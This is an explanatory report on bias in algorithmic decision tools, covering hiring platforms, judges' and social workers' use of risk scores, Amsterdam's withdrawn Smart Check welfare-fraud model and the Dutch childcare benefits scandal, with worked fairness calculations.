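People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of Barcelona's active workforce, but the records contain none of them. Galdón-Clavell found this by comparing the records with official labour statistics. A standard audit of impact ratios by age would have missed the problem, because a group with no candidates has no selection rate to compare.

Older people may not have registered with the service, or employers and analysts may have excluded them. TalentClue lets users filter candidates by age and sex, and the agency kept no record of when analysts used these filters. Someone may also have removed older people from the dataset while preparing it. Because older people are completely absent from the data, it is worth checking for an error before concluding that the service turned away every older job seeker in five years.

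The same comparison could show other employers which groups their advertisements or online forms fail to attract.

### Changes over five years

The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates in Barcelona fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Over the same period, the overall rate fell from about 18% to 9%, possibly because more people were competing for each vacancy. A lower overall rate shrinks the gap in percentage points even if women's relative chances stay the same, but halving both sexes' rates would have left a gap of about 3.3 points.

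The actual gap was smaller than that, so women's relative position seems to have improved as well. If there were about equal numbers of men and women, the rates would have been roughly 21% for men and 15% for women in 2017, an impact ratio of 0.69, and about 9.7% and 8.4% in 2022, a ratio of 0.87. The agency would have failed the four-fifths rule in 2017 and passed it in 2022, although Galdón-Clavell found no record of a retrained model or a deliberate reform.

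An audit can therefore go out of date even if nobody changes the software. Galdón-Clavell recommends that organisations monitor their systems continuously as well as auditing them periodically. Eticas might gain business from this advice, but the figures support it. A single ratio for all five years would have hidden both the early gap and the later improvement. Bommasani and colleagues combine four years of pymetrics records in the same way, so their results don't show whether the disparities were growing or shrinking.

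### What vendors and employers don't disclose

TalentClue did not tell the agency or the auditors whether its search looked for exact words or similar meanings, how much weight it gave to different details, or whether the company had ever tested it for fairness. Galdón-Clavell therefore could not separate the platform's influence from the analysts'.

The vendor was partly to blame, but the agency also kept no record of the analysts' search words, the profiles that the platform left out, or the reasons for rejecting candidates. Even if TalentClue had disclosed everything, an investigator could not have worked out why a particular woman was left off a shortlist. A public body can require disclosure in its contracts with vendors, as Galdón-Clavell recommends, but it also has to keep its own records.

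Brookings' *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring* describes a review of 18 vendors of hiring assessments and reports that the industry rarely discloses its methods. More recently, Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* reported tests of two recruitment platforms in which the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts. The platforms gave little or no explanation of how they calculated the scores.

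pymetrics was unusually open. It gave Bommasani and colleagues its data voluntarily, under an agreement that let it remove confidential information from their paper but not block the findings. The researchers worry that their results will discourage other vendors from doing the same, and suggest that lawmakers consider requiring access, as the European Union does for research on very large online platforms. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, pymetrics' owner, Harver, did not respond to a request for comment.

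Employers have their own reason to want this information. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Bana says that the hiring company bears the legal risk, though a lawsuit against the vendor Workday is testing how far vendors are liable too.

Even with pymetrics' cooperation, the researchers could not identify the cause of the disparities. In the interview with Smith, Bana guessed that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures how much risk players will take by having them inflate balloons, and people who have been poor may be more cautious than people who have always had money. The employees whose results trained the models may also have included few Black or Asian people. Researchers could test both explanations by retraining the models without certain games or on different employees' results, much as Obermeyer and colleagues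 retrained a healthcare model on different labels.

The records also do not show whether the employers would have been fairer without pymetrics. The study did not compare these tools with the résumé screening or interviews they replaced, though Stanford HAI says that the tools "increase racial bias". Bana suggests that employers let a random sample of applicants through the first stage, whatever their scores, and see how they do at work. If applicants the model would have rejected did as well as those it recommended, the employer would have no good reason to keep using a test that excludes more Black applicants.

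## Trials with the people who act on a system's advice

The pymetrics records end with a recommendation, and Barcelona Activa kept no record of why its analysts rejected anyone. Yet the same scores can produce different outcomes depending on who acts on them. Suppose a tool recommends 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women for interview. One recruiter accepts the whole list. A second accepts all the men but drops ten women. A third accepts the whole list and adds ten men the tool had rejected. The impact ratio for women is 1.00 with the first recruiter, 0.80 with the second and 0.83 with the third.

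To measure the effect of advice, researchers have to estimate what people would have decided without it. The most reliable way is to choose at random which cases come with advice, so that the two sets of cases otherwise differ only by chance. A before-and-after comparison is weaker, because a court that adopts a risk score may also get new judges or a new law at the same time.

Difference-in-differences estimates the effect of a system's advice by subtracting the change in cases the advice didn't cover from the change in cases it did. If lenient decisions rise from 30% to 50% in the covered cases and from 20% to 25% in the others, the estimated effect is 20 − 5 = 15 percentage points. The estimate is right only if both rates would have changed by the same amount without the advice.

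### Too much trust and too little

You can't tell from the share of recommendations someone overrides whether they trust a tool too much (automation bias) or too little. Suppose a tool makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. A reviewer who accepts them all makes 20 mistakes, and one who overrides exactly the 20 wrong ones makes none. But a reviewer who overrides 20 at random will, on average, reverse 16 good recommendations and correct four bad ones, which leaves 32 mistakes. Human review improves accuracy only if people are good at choosing what to override. It can also be unfair if they give one group the benefit of the doubt more often than another.

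The training and screen designs that Leslie recommends are meant to help people tell good advice from bad. More trust is not always better, because someone who ignores a biased tool at least keeps its bias out of the decision.

### Biased advice in the laboratory

In some of the early experiments, published in 2019, Green and Chen asked online participants to estimate the risk that defendants would miss court or be arrested again. Participants who saw a risk score still did worse than the score alone. Seeing the score also led to higher estimates for Black defendants and lower ones for white defendants. In *Better Together?* (2025), Grimon and Mills warn that findings from online experiments may not carry over to complex social policy settings, where professionals make the decisions.

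*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger hiring experiment at the University of Washington. Its 528 participants chose the best candidates for 16 jobs, from computer systems analyst to housekeeper, among equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men. According to TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, the participants worked through 1,526 screening scenarios in all. Some had no AI advice, and others received recommendations from a simulated AI, which let the researchers control how biased the advice was.

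Without AI, or with neutral AI, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. HR Dive reports that people given moderately biased advice came to favour the same group as the AI, whether that was white or non-white candidates. Those given severely biased advice were only slightly less biased than the recommendations. *BiasLab* (2026) reports that people chose the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time, so TechRepublic's headline presents a maximum as if it were typical.

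The equal rates without AI are good evidence that the recommendations caused the bias. But the participants weren't necessarily careless. The candidates were equally qualified, so anyone who accepted a recommendation still chose a suitable person, and no single case contained a mistake to correct. The bias would show only in a count of many decisions, which a recruiter who fills one vacancy at a time may never see. Asking recruiters to check each recommendation is therefore a poor defence against this kind of bias.

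The experiment is probably better evidence of how people respond to bias than of how much harm current tools do. The researchers set the bias themselves, and the paired tests of recent models mostly found small racial gaps.

### Sentencing in Virginia

In the early 2000s, Virginia added a risk score to its sentencing guidelines for nonviolent felonies to keep many low-risk offenders out of jail and prison. Judges could still sentence as they saw fit. To see whether judges used the score, Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants just below the cut-off for a lenient recommendation with those just above it. The two groups should be similar apart from the recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

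The judges, though, gave an alternative to jail or prison to fewer than half of the defendants the tool recommended for one. Stevenson and Doleac used difference-in-differences to estimate the effect of adopting the score. They found no change in overall incarceration, because shorter terms for people with low scores offset longer terms for people with high ones. They also found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the score less over time.

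Many of the overrides favoured young defendants. The score counted youth as a sign of risk, and people under 23 reoffend more. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, because they consider young people less to blame for what they do. These were the estimated changes for young defendants relative to older ones:

| | With judges free to override | If judges had followed every recommendation |
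|---|---|---|
| Chance of jail or prison | +4 points | +15 points |
| Sentence length | +12% | +53% |

A judge who overrides the tool can therefore be deliberately pursuing a different goal, even if the override looks like an error by the tool's standard. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that strict adherence to the tool would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young defendants. Whether the judges' discretion was fairer depends on how much weight a sentence should give to blame and how much to risk.

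Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the score changed racial disparities statewide, though their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' relative sentence lengths. In the courts where judges responded most to the score, the racial gap widened, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges sentenced white defendants more leniently than Black defendants with the same score.

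Virginia also introduced a score for sex offenders that allowed longer sentences for those at high risk, but their sentences fell on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected judges from political attack if someone they treated leniently went on to reoffend. Evidence from Kentucky fits this explanation.

### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

Kentucky's judges already had risk assessments before June 2011, when a new law recommended that they set no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) explains that the risk score came from 12 questions and ran from 0 to 24. Judges saw only a label: low risk for 0 to 5, moderate for 6 to 13, and high for 14 or more.

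Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction. Before the law, judges set no money bail in 31% of cases. The law raised this rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants by about 15 percentage points, relative to the change for high-risk defendants. The law also required judges to consider the risk labels, so some of the increase may have come from judges who had previously ignored them. After accounting for this, Albright (2025) estimated that recommendations alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the cut-off. The proposed reason is that a judge who follows a recommendation can share the blame with the legislature if the defendant commits a crime.

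Black defendants benefited less than white defendants. The 2024 version, which covers 142,089 cases, estimates that lenient decisions increased by 9.4 percentage points for Black defendants and 17.5 points for white defendants. Black defendants were 9.3 points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail. If judges had followed the recommendations in every case, the gap would still have been 3.3 points, because Black defendants had higher scores on average.

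This could happen even if each judge treated Black and white defendants the same. Suppose a rural judge responds to the law by raising the rate of lenient decisions from 30% to 50% for all defendants, and a city judge raises it from 30% to 35% for all defendants. If 80% of white defendants appear before the rural judge and 80% of Black defendants before the city judge, the rate rises by 17 percentage points for white defendants and 8 for Black defendants.

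Something like this seems to have happened in Kentucky. When Albright's analysis allowed the law's effect to vary by judge, the racial difference in that effect shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges responded less to the law where more of their defendants were Black, perhaps because they expected less political protection there. But this pattern lost statistical significance once Albright accounted for whether a county was rural, so the cause is uncertain. Whatever the cause, reviewing one judge's decisions at a time would miss most of the disparity, so the state would have to compare judges with each other.

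The recommendations were not randomly assigned, so the estimates are reliable only if high-risk cases are a good guide to what would have happened without the law. That assumption is hard to check because only about three months of earlier data used the same scoring method.

The effect on release was also smaller than the effect on bail decisions. In a policy brief, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the tool. Some defendants who avoided money bail would presumably have paid it and gone home anyway.

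### A randomised trial with a judge in Wisconsin

Dane County, Wisconsin, provides stronger evidence about cause and effect. At a first hearing after arrest, the judge decides whether to require cash bail or accept a signature bond, which needs no deposit. The Public Safety Assessment scores the risk that a person will miss court, commit a crime or commit a violent crime before trial. It uses criminal history and age, but not race or sex. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation.

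In the trial, which Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, the judge received the assessment in some cases and not in others. Court staff numbered cases in the order they arrived, which made the assignment effectively random. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 of the cases:

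| Judge's decision | Without the assessment (943 cases) | With the assessment (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, as recommended | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Signature bond, when the tool recommended cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Cash bail, when the tool recommended a signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Cash bail, as recommended | 15.8% | 18.2% |

The assessment increased the judge's agreement with the tool's recommendations from 69.9% to 75.5%. It hardly changed the overall share of people who had to post cash bail, which was 25.2% without it and 25.6% with it. When the judge had the assessment and still disagreed, it was mostly to be more lenient.

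Selective labels make it harder to tell whether the decisions improved, but random assignment gets around this problem. Suppose there are 100 cases of each kind. Without the assessment, the judge gives signature bonds to 60 people who stay out of trouble and 15 who don't. With it, the numbers are 63 and 12. Both sets of cases should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If three more of them got one, three fewer faced unnecessary cash bail:

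change in false positives = −(change in true negatives)

The judge also gave signature bonds to three fewer people who then got into trouble, so there were six fewer mistakes per 100 cases.

In the real trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's mistakes, either overall or among white, non-white, male or female defendants. They also estimated that if the tool had made the decisions, it would have required unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did, especially for non-white defendants. No case was decided this way, so the method gives a range of possible results, but the range was narrow enough to support that conclusion. Decisions by Llama 3, a language model from 2024, were also harsher than the judge's.

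The judge's discretion therefore protected people, particularly non-white defendants, from a harsher tool. But the tool didn't make the judge more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues present the analysis as an illustration of their method, because it uses interim data. Grimon and Mills point out that the published trial evaluated only one judge, so it provides little evidence about how judges differ, which mattered most in Kentucky.

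The design of a trial can affect its result too. A judge who often sees scores may start to judge the cases without scores differently, which would make the scores' effect look smaller. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulations based on the Dane County cases, with hypothetical judges added, to examine how this behaviour distorts estimates of the effect.

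A related trial took place in four Utah counties, where judges made the first bail decision online, without a live hearing, based on the charges, a police statement and any criminal records they looked up (*Triage Score*, 2026). The researchers obtained the documents the judges had read, which should make it easier to work out what a score adds to the information a judge already has.

### A trial in child protection

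The best evidence that people and a tool can do better together comes from Grimon and Mills's experiment in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday to decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random half of households, they could look up a score from 1 to 20 for each child, which predicted the chance that the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. The trial ran for 17 months and covered 4,681 children.

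The score mainly summarised a family's past contact with the agency. It didn't use race or the new allegation, so the workers had important information that the tool lacked. Before the trial, they practised on examples that showed why the score couldn't settle a case. State law requires an investigation when there is a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the family has no history and the score is low, but a high score doesn't justify an investigation if the allegation doesn't meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect.

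Grimon and Mills measured harm from hospital records, which do not depend on the agency's own decisions. Access to the score reduced their index of harm by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Hospital admissions involving injuries fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children, but the p-value of 0.068 is just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The index result calls for some caution because the researchers had chosen its six parts in advance but not how to combine them, though other ways of combining them gave similar results.

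The workers investigated more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those who stayed healthy. They did this without carrying out more investigations overall or simply sending investigators to the children with the highest scores. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score left them more time to think about the new allegation in light of the family's history.

The evidence on fairness is encouraging but weaker. Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children had higher levels of harm without the tool. The estimated gaps were 50% to 80% smaller with it, but none of these reductions was statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant combined result, which Grimon and Mills traced to an error in their use of statistical software.

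The tool also appeared to make investigations fairer. Without it, workers were nearly twice as likely to investigate Black children as other children with similar scores. With it, they investigated low-scoring Black children at about the same rate as other low-scoring children. But the sample contained only 170 Black children, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23.

Grimon and Mills estimate that relying on the tool alone would have produced worse results than having workers use it, and would have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income families. This comparison was not randomised, because the agency couldn't legally decide whom to investigate by score alone.

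Extra information seems to have helped the Colorado workers, but it isn't enough by itself. The Dane County judge also had information that the tool lacked, and became no more accurate with its advice. The hospital doctors in Obermeyer's study could read their patients' records, yet corrected little of the care-management tool's bias. Unlike them, the Colorado workers discussed each case as a group and knew exactly what the score left out. Both are plausible reasons for their success, but the trial didn't test them separately.

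### Whether training and interface changes work

Wilson and colleagues tested one intervention. Before screening candidates, some participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link groups with ideas such as high status. The researchers report that this could make people 13% more likely to choose candidates who went against common stereotypes about race and status. That is a useful effect for a short exercise, but it is small compared with the influence of the biased recommendations. The result also doesn't show whether the effect lasts for weeks of ordinary work.

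Kentucky's reform in effect changed what judges saw in addition to a score they already had. It altered thousands of decisions and widened a racial gap, so an interface change can have a large effect and still be unfair. A team that adds a recommended action to a screen should check how different users respond to it, even if the predictions stay the same.

Another option is to show advice only when it is likely to help. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the Dane County data to derive a rule that shows the judge the assessment only for people with several serious risk factors. They estimated that the rule would reduce the error rate by only about one percentage point compared with never showing the assessment, and nobody has yet tried it in that court.

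The Colorado trial can't show whether training works, because workers in both halves of the trial had the same training. At the end, supervisors still remembered that the score summarised only a family's history, which suggests that they had retained what they were taught. The tool seemed to reduce disparities more in larger teams, but the county hadn't assigned workers to teams at random. Workers received no explanation of why a particular score was high or low, so the results in Colorado didn't depend on explanations, though they may still help elsewhere.

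An employer could test its own remedies fairly cheaply. It could randomly assign recruiters to different training or screens, give them practice applications with some deliberately bad recommendations, and count how many good and bad ones they override for each group. To catch the kind of bias in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, it would also need to include equally good candidates and compare whom the recruiters chose across the whole set.

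## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model, from training data to withdrawal

In 2019 the city of Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to choose which welfare applications it should investigate. The city found the first version biased, corrected it, tried it on real applicants in 2023 and abandoned it the same year. Galdón-Clavell points out that there are few independent evaluations of public-sector AI systems in use. Smart Check is unusual because the city released the model and its documentation and let outsiders test it. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports analysed the results, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) tells the story of the people involved.

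Before Smart Check, caseworkers screened every application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who could request bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes unannounced. An investigation could delay needed money. More than half of investigations found no wrongdoing, according to Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening, flag fewer people and be right more often. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

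### Training on past investigations

The training data came from 3,400 past investigations, each labelled as "investigation worthy" or not. The city admitted that staff could interpret this term subjectively, so the labels could carry their biases into the model.

The data also left out everyone whom caseworkers had never thought worth investigating. More than half of the training cases had the "investigation worthy" label, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of real cases. This affects what a score means. Suppose half of the training cases deserve investigation, but only 7% of new applications do, and the two sets are otherwise alike. The odds for an applicant who scores 0.56 are then

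0.56/0.44 × 0.07/0.93 = 0.096

which is a probability of about 9%. A score that seems to mean "more likely than not" would be wrong about ten times out of eleven.

### An explainable model with 15 inputs

The city chose an explainable boosting machine, which calculates a score mostly by adding the separate effects of its inputs, so staff can see what raised the score. Smart Check flagged applicants who scored above 0.56. Its 15 inputs included the applicant's assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. They did not include sex, nationality or ethnicity, and the team tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes.

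*The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022) says bias often arises because a model uses sensitive information such as age or gender. The city published it in May 2022, the same month its analysts found heavy bias in a model that used neither nationality nor sex.

The city first considered using age as an input but dropped it after welfare recipients objected. Not all experts consider age unacceptable. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, lists age and missed appointments as suitable criteria in *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, its advice on choosing which existing recipients to re-examine. It also considers some complex models too hard to explain for this purpose, a problem Amsterdam meant to avoid with its choice of model.

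### Four measures of the first model

To test the first model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 17.68% | 13.70% |
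| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.33% | 39.60% |

By the first three measures, the model was worse for non-Dutch applicants. By the fourth, it was worse for Dutch applicants, because a flag against a Dutch person was more likely to be a mistake. The percentages imply these numbers for every 1,000 applicants in each group:

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
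|---|---|---|
| Rightly flagged | 354 | 209 |
| Wrongly flagged | 177 | 137 |
| Missed | 243 | 261 |
| Rightly not flagged | 226 | 393 |

About 60% of the non-Dutch cases and 47% of the Dutch cases therefore deserved investigation, according to the labels. As with the lender's model, the measures give conflicting results because the base rates differ.

The city chose to equalise the second measure, the share of each group wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the fourth as too focused on the model's efficiency. The chosen measure is also practical because it requires checking only the people the model flags. But honest applicants in the two groups can still face different risks of being wrongly flagged. If the model had wrongly flagged 15% of each group, the false positive rate would have been 37% for non-Dutch applicants and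 28% for Dutch applicants.

By the city's measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch applicants. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often.

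### Reweighting the training data

To correct the bias, the city used reweighting, which makes some training cases count for more than others without changing any labels. In the standard version,

weight = (group's share of all cases × label's share of all cases) / share of cases with both

Suppose 1,000 past cases include 400 people with a non-Western nationality and 600 with a Western nationality, and that 60% of the non-Western group and 45% of the Western group have the "investigation worthy" label.

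| | Cases | Weight | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 240 | 0.85 | 204 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 160 | 1.23 | 196 |
| Western, worth investigating | 270 | 1.13 | 306 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 330 | 0.89 | 294 |

After weighting, 51% of each group has the label, so nationality no longer predicts it. Amsterdam's weights went in the same directions. Weighting is a sensible correction if past caseworkers were too suspicious of non-Western applicants. If the groups really did differ, it teaches the model something false. It is impossible to tell which is true from the labels alone.

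On the earlier applications, the reweighted model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, as the city had intended. Internal tests suggested that it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had not tried to correct the bias against men, which remained. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other people, and the gap grew after reweighting, but the city had not checked for bias against parents.

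The reason for the parents' result is unknown. Reweighting may have made the model rely less on an input linked to migration and more on one linked to family housing, which would raise parents' scores.

*Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to show that reweighting can harm a minority group. The simulation covered 3,000 generated datasets about an imaginary medical condition, which affected 13.5% of the minority and 10% of the majority. Reweighting narrowed the gap in missed cases between the groups, but about three-quarters of the narrowing came from missing more cases in the minority. The minority's miss rate rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 extra missed cases per 10,000 members. Overall accuracy barely changed, so a team that checked only accuracy would not have noticed the harm.

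Reweighting affects the smaller group more because it pulls both groups towards the overall rate, which is closer to the larger group's own. In a fraud check it harms different people, because applicants the model misses are spared an investigation. The group with the lower recorded rate is worse off, since the model now estimates a higher risk of fraud for its members.

The models in the simulation also used each person's group as an input. Smart Check didn't, so reweighting could affect nationality groups only through inputs correlated with nationality. Ionescu and colleagues warn that the effects may be less predictable in such cases.

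### Whether improving one measure must worsen another

After reweighting, the groups differed less in wrongful flags but more in the share of flags that were wrong. According to Lighthouse Reports, when base rates differ, reducing bias on one measure is mathematically guaranteed to increase it on another.

The impossibility theorems don't go that far. They rule out exact equality on certain combinations of measures, but an unequal model can still become less unequal on all of them. Suppose a better model made half as many mistakes of each kind in each group as Amsterdam's first model:

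| Gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants | First model | Half as many mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18.5 points | 15.6 points |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 4.0 points | 2.0 points |
| False positive rate | 18.0 points | 9.0 points |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 6.3 points | 1.1 points |

Every gap shrinks, although the base rates are still 60% and 47%. A team with better inputs or labels can therefore improve several measures at once.

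Reweighting adds no information, so it is more likely to involve a trade-off, but it can still improve two measures at once. In the simulation, the gap between groups in the share of people flagged fell from 4.1 to 2.1 points, and the gap in miss rates fell from 10.3 to 2.1 points. Ionescu and colleagues did not report the share of flags that were wrong, and that share may have become more unequal between groups.

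In Amsterdam, that measure was already worse for Dutch applicants. A correction that made the model flag them more often and others less often was likely to widen the gap. Lighthouse Reports therefore correctly describes what happened to this model, but is wrong that it was inevitable.

### The 2023 pilot

The city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register (a public database of government algorithms), describes the safeguards. An enforcement officer first checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second officer investigated it, and an employee from another department made the final decision. Staff had training and written instructions to guard against automation bias.

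Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. Both biases were the reverse of the first model's. The number of investigations rose, but the chance that an investigation would find a problem barely changed.

Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, gives a more favourable account. In a final evaluation, it reports, the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. This conflicts with Lighthouse Reports' account, because if investigations rise and the same share of them find a problem, the number of needless investigations must rise too. Lighthouse Reports has published the aggregate data behind its analysis, so its version is easier to check. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, marks the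 model as out of use but still lists better detection and more equal treatment as advantages.

The excess of flags has a likely explanation. The threshold was too low for a population in which far fewer people deserved investigation than in the training data. The city could have raised it, but that wouldn't explain why the bias reversed. There are several other possibilities:

- The people who applied in 2023 may have differed from earlier applicants. A correction that works through inputs linked to nationality can fail if those links change, much as fairness corrections for X-ray models failed in new hospitals.
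- Staff may have judged the pilot applications differently from the experts who re-examined the earlier ones.
- Some of the differences may be due to chance. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women. That is a 22% difference, but the z-value is only 1.43, too low to be statistically significant. With more wrongful flags, the same relative difference could be significant.

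The pilot was also biased in the same direction as the caseworkers, which might be a coincidence. Using an explainable model didn't settle whether it was, because the model could show why one applicant had a high score, but not whether staff had judged that applicant correctly or why a whole group's results had changed.

### Testing a model without seeing the data

European data protection law prevented the city from giving journalists individual applicants' records. Instead, Lighthouse Reports wrote tests, city staff ran them on the real data, and the city returned only totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this remote access as the first of its kind, to the newsroom's knowledge. The totals covered sex, three age limits, Dutch and Western citizenship, and full-time and part-time parenthood. They also covered the training data, the earlier applications and the pilot,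 so the journalists could follow the model from one stage to the next.

The method depends on trusting the organisation under investigation. The city could have sent false figures, though Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of this, and the results largely matched the city's internal reports. More seriously, the city could not fully reproduce its own work. It could not recreate the original split between training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding errors. The main findings were substantively the same, but small differences between groups deserve less confidence. Keeping a fixed copy of the data and the original split would prevent this problem.

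Separate totals for sex and nationality also can't show how the model treated combinations of the two, such as women with a non-Western nationality. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that reweighting by nationality might leave this kind of bias in place.

### The argument over stopping

The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, told the city to stop the project in March 2022, long before the pilot. One member, Anke van der Vliet, said, "Everyone was against it." The council argued that using age was discriminatory and that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed some inputs in response but continued the project.

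According to Openresearch.amsterdam, citizen participation played a crucial role in the model's development. The Council changed the model's inputs, but it mainly advised the city to abandon the project, and the city took 20 months to do so.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the Council would never have accepted Smart Check because its members were too emotional about the benefits system and afraid of another scandal. He and others on the team wanted about another year to improve the model, although he conceded that the city could not say for certain that the model didn't discriminate. The city's leaders did not oppose algorithms in general. In an October 2023 letter, the City of Amsterdam acknowledged the risk of bias but called a ban undesirable and unnecessary.

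In early November, De Zwart recommended stopping the pilot. He argued that the model unavoidably risked automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown the model was useful enough to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot, and the city council agreed the following April. The city estimates that the project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

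Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, objects that the decision returned applicants to caseworkers who were also biased. Van der Vliet agrees that the caseworkers discriminated and says the Council had always said so. They disagree about whether a model was the right remedy. The pilot did not show that Smart Check was fairer or better at finding errors, which weakens Berkers's case. The city still had to deal with its caseworkers' bias, and by June 2025 it had postponed a promised report on the subject several times.

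Bodaar now says the city will not use AI to evaluate welfare applications again. De Zwart suggested that the city instead look for people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. According to the Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool*, Amsterdam has used an algorithm since July 2025 to identify eligible requests for municipal tax relief, and a member of staff makes the final decision. The tool speeds up help for applicants but doesn't find eligible people who haven't applied.

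## Deciding whether to deploy: inquiries, cancelled systems and the case for prediction

Amsterdam tested Smart Check in a short pilot before relying on it, so its mistakes could affect only about 1,600 people. Other governments deployed systems with much less testing, and inquiries later had to work out what had gone wrong. A decision to deploy can be unfair even when the software works as intended, for example if its mistakes ruin people or a simpler method would have worked as well. Refusing to deploy can also be unfair, because the officials or rules that a system would replace may treat some groups worse.

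### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance and works out afterwards what each family should have received. In 2013 it began using a "risk classification model" to decide which applications to check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model worked. The developers compared correct and incorrect past applications, and the model gave each new application points for several dozen risk factors. The authority approved low-scoring applications automatically. A civil servant reviewed the highest-scoring ones without being told why they had scored high, and the family's payments stopped during the review.

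One of the factors was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and applicants who weren't Dutch citizens got higher risk scores. The model therefore treated people differently by nationality, even if it didn't distinguish Ghanaians from Poles, and the government was wrong to tell Amnesty International that this did not make nationality a risk factor. Officials also searched for suspects by nationality without the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

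The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million over its records of applicants' dual nationality. According to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*, the regulator called the processing of this data "unlawful, discriminatory and therefore improper". The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the tax authority should have deleted such data in 2014 but still held it on 1.4 million Dutch citizens in 2018.

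The authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. Many fell into debt, and some lost their homes or their marriages. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

### Separating the model from the policy

The model influenced whom the authority checked, and the rules determined how much a family had to repay for a mistake. A missing signature, or a late payment of the family's own share of the fees, was enough for the authority to reclaim everything it had paid. If a family received €12,000 and failed to pay €200 of its own share, the authority could demand the full €12,000, whereas a proportionate rule might have led to a small correction.

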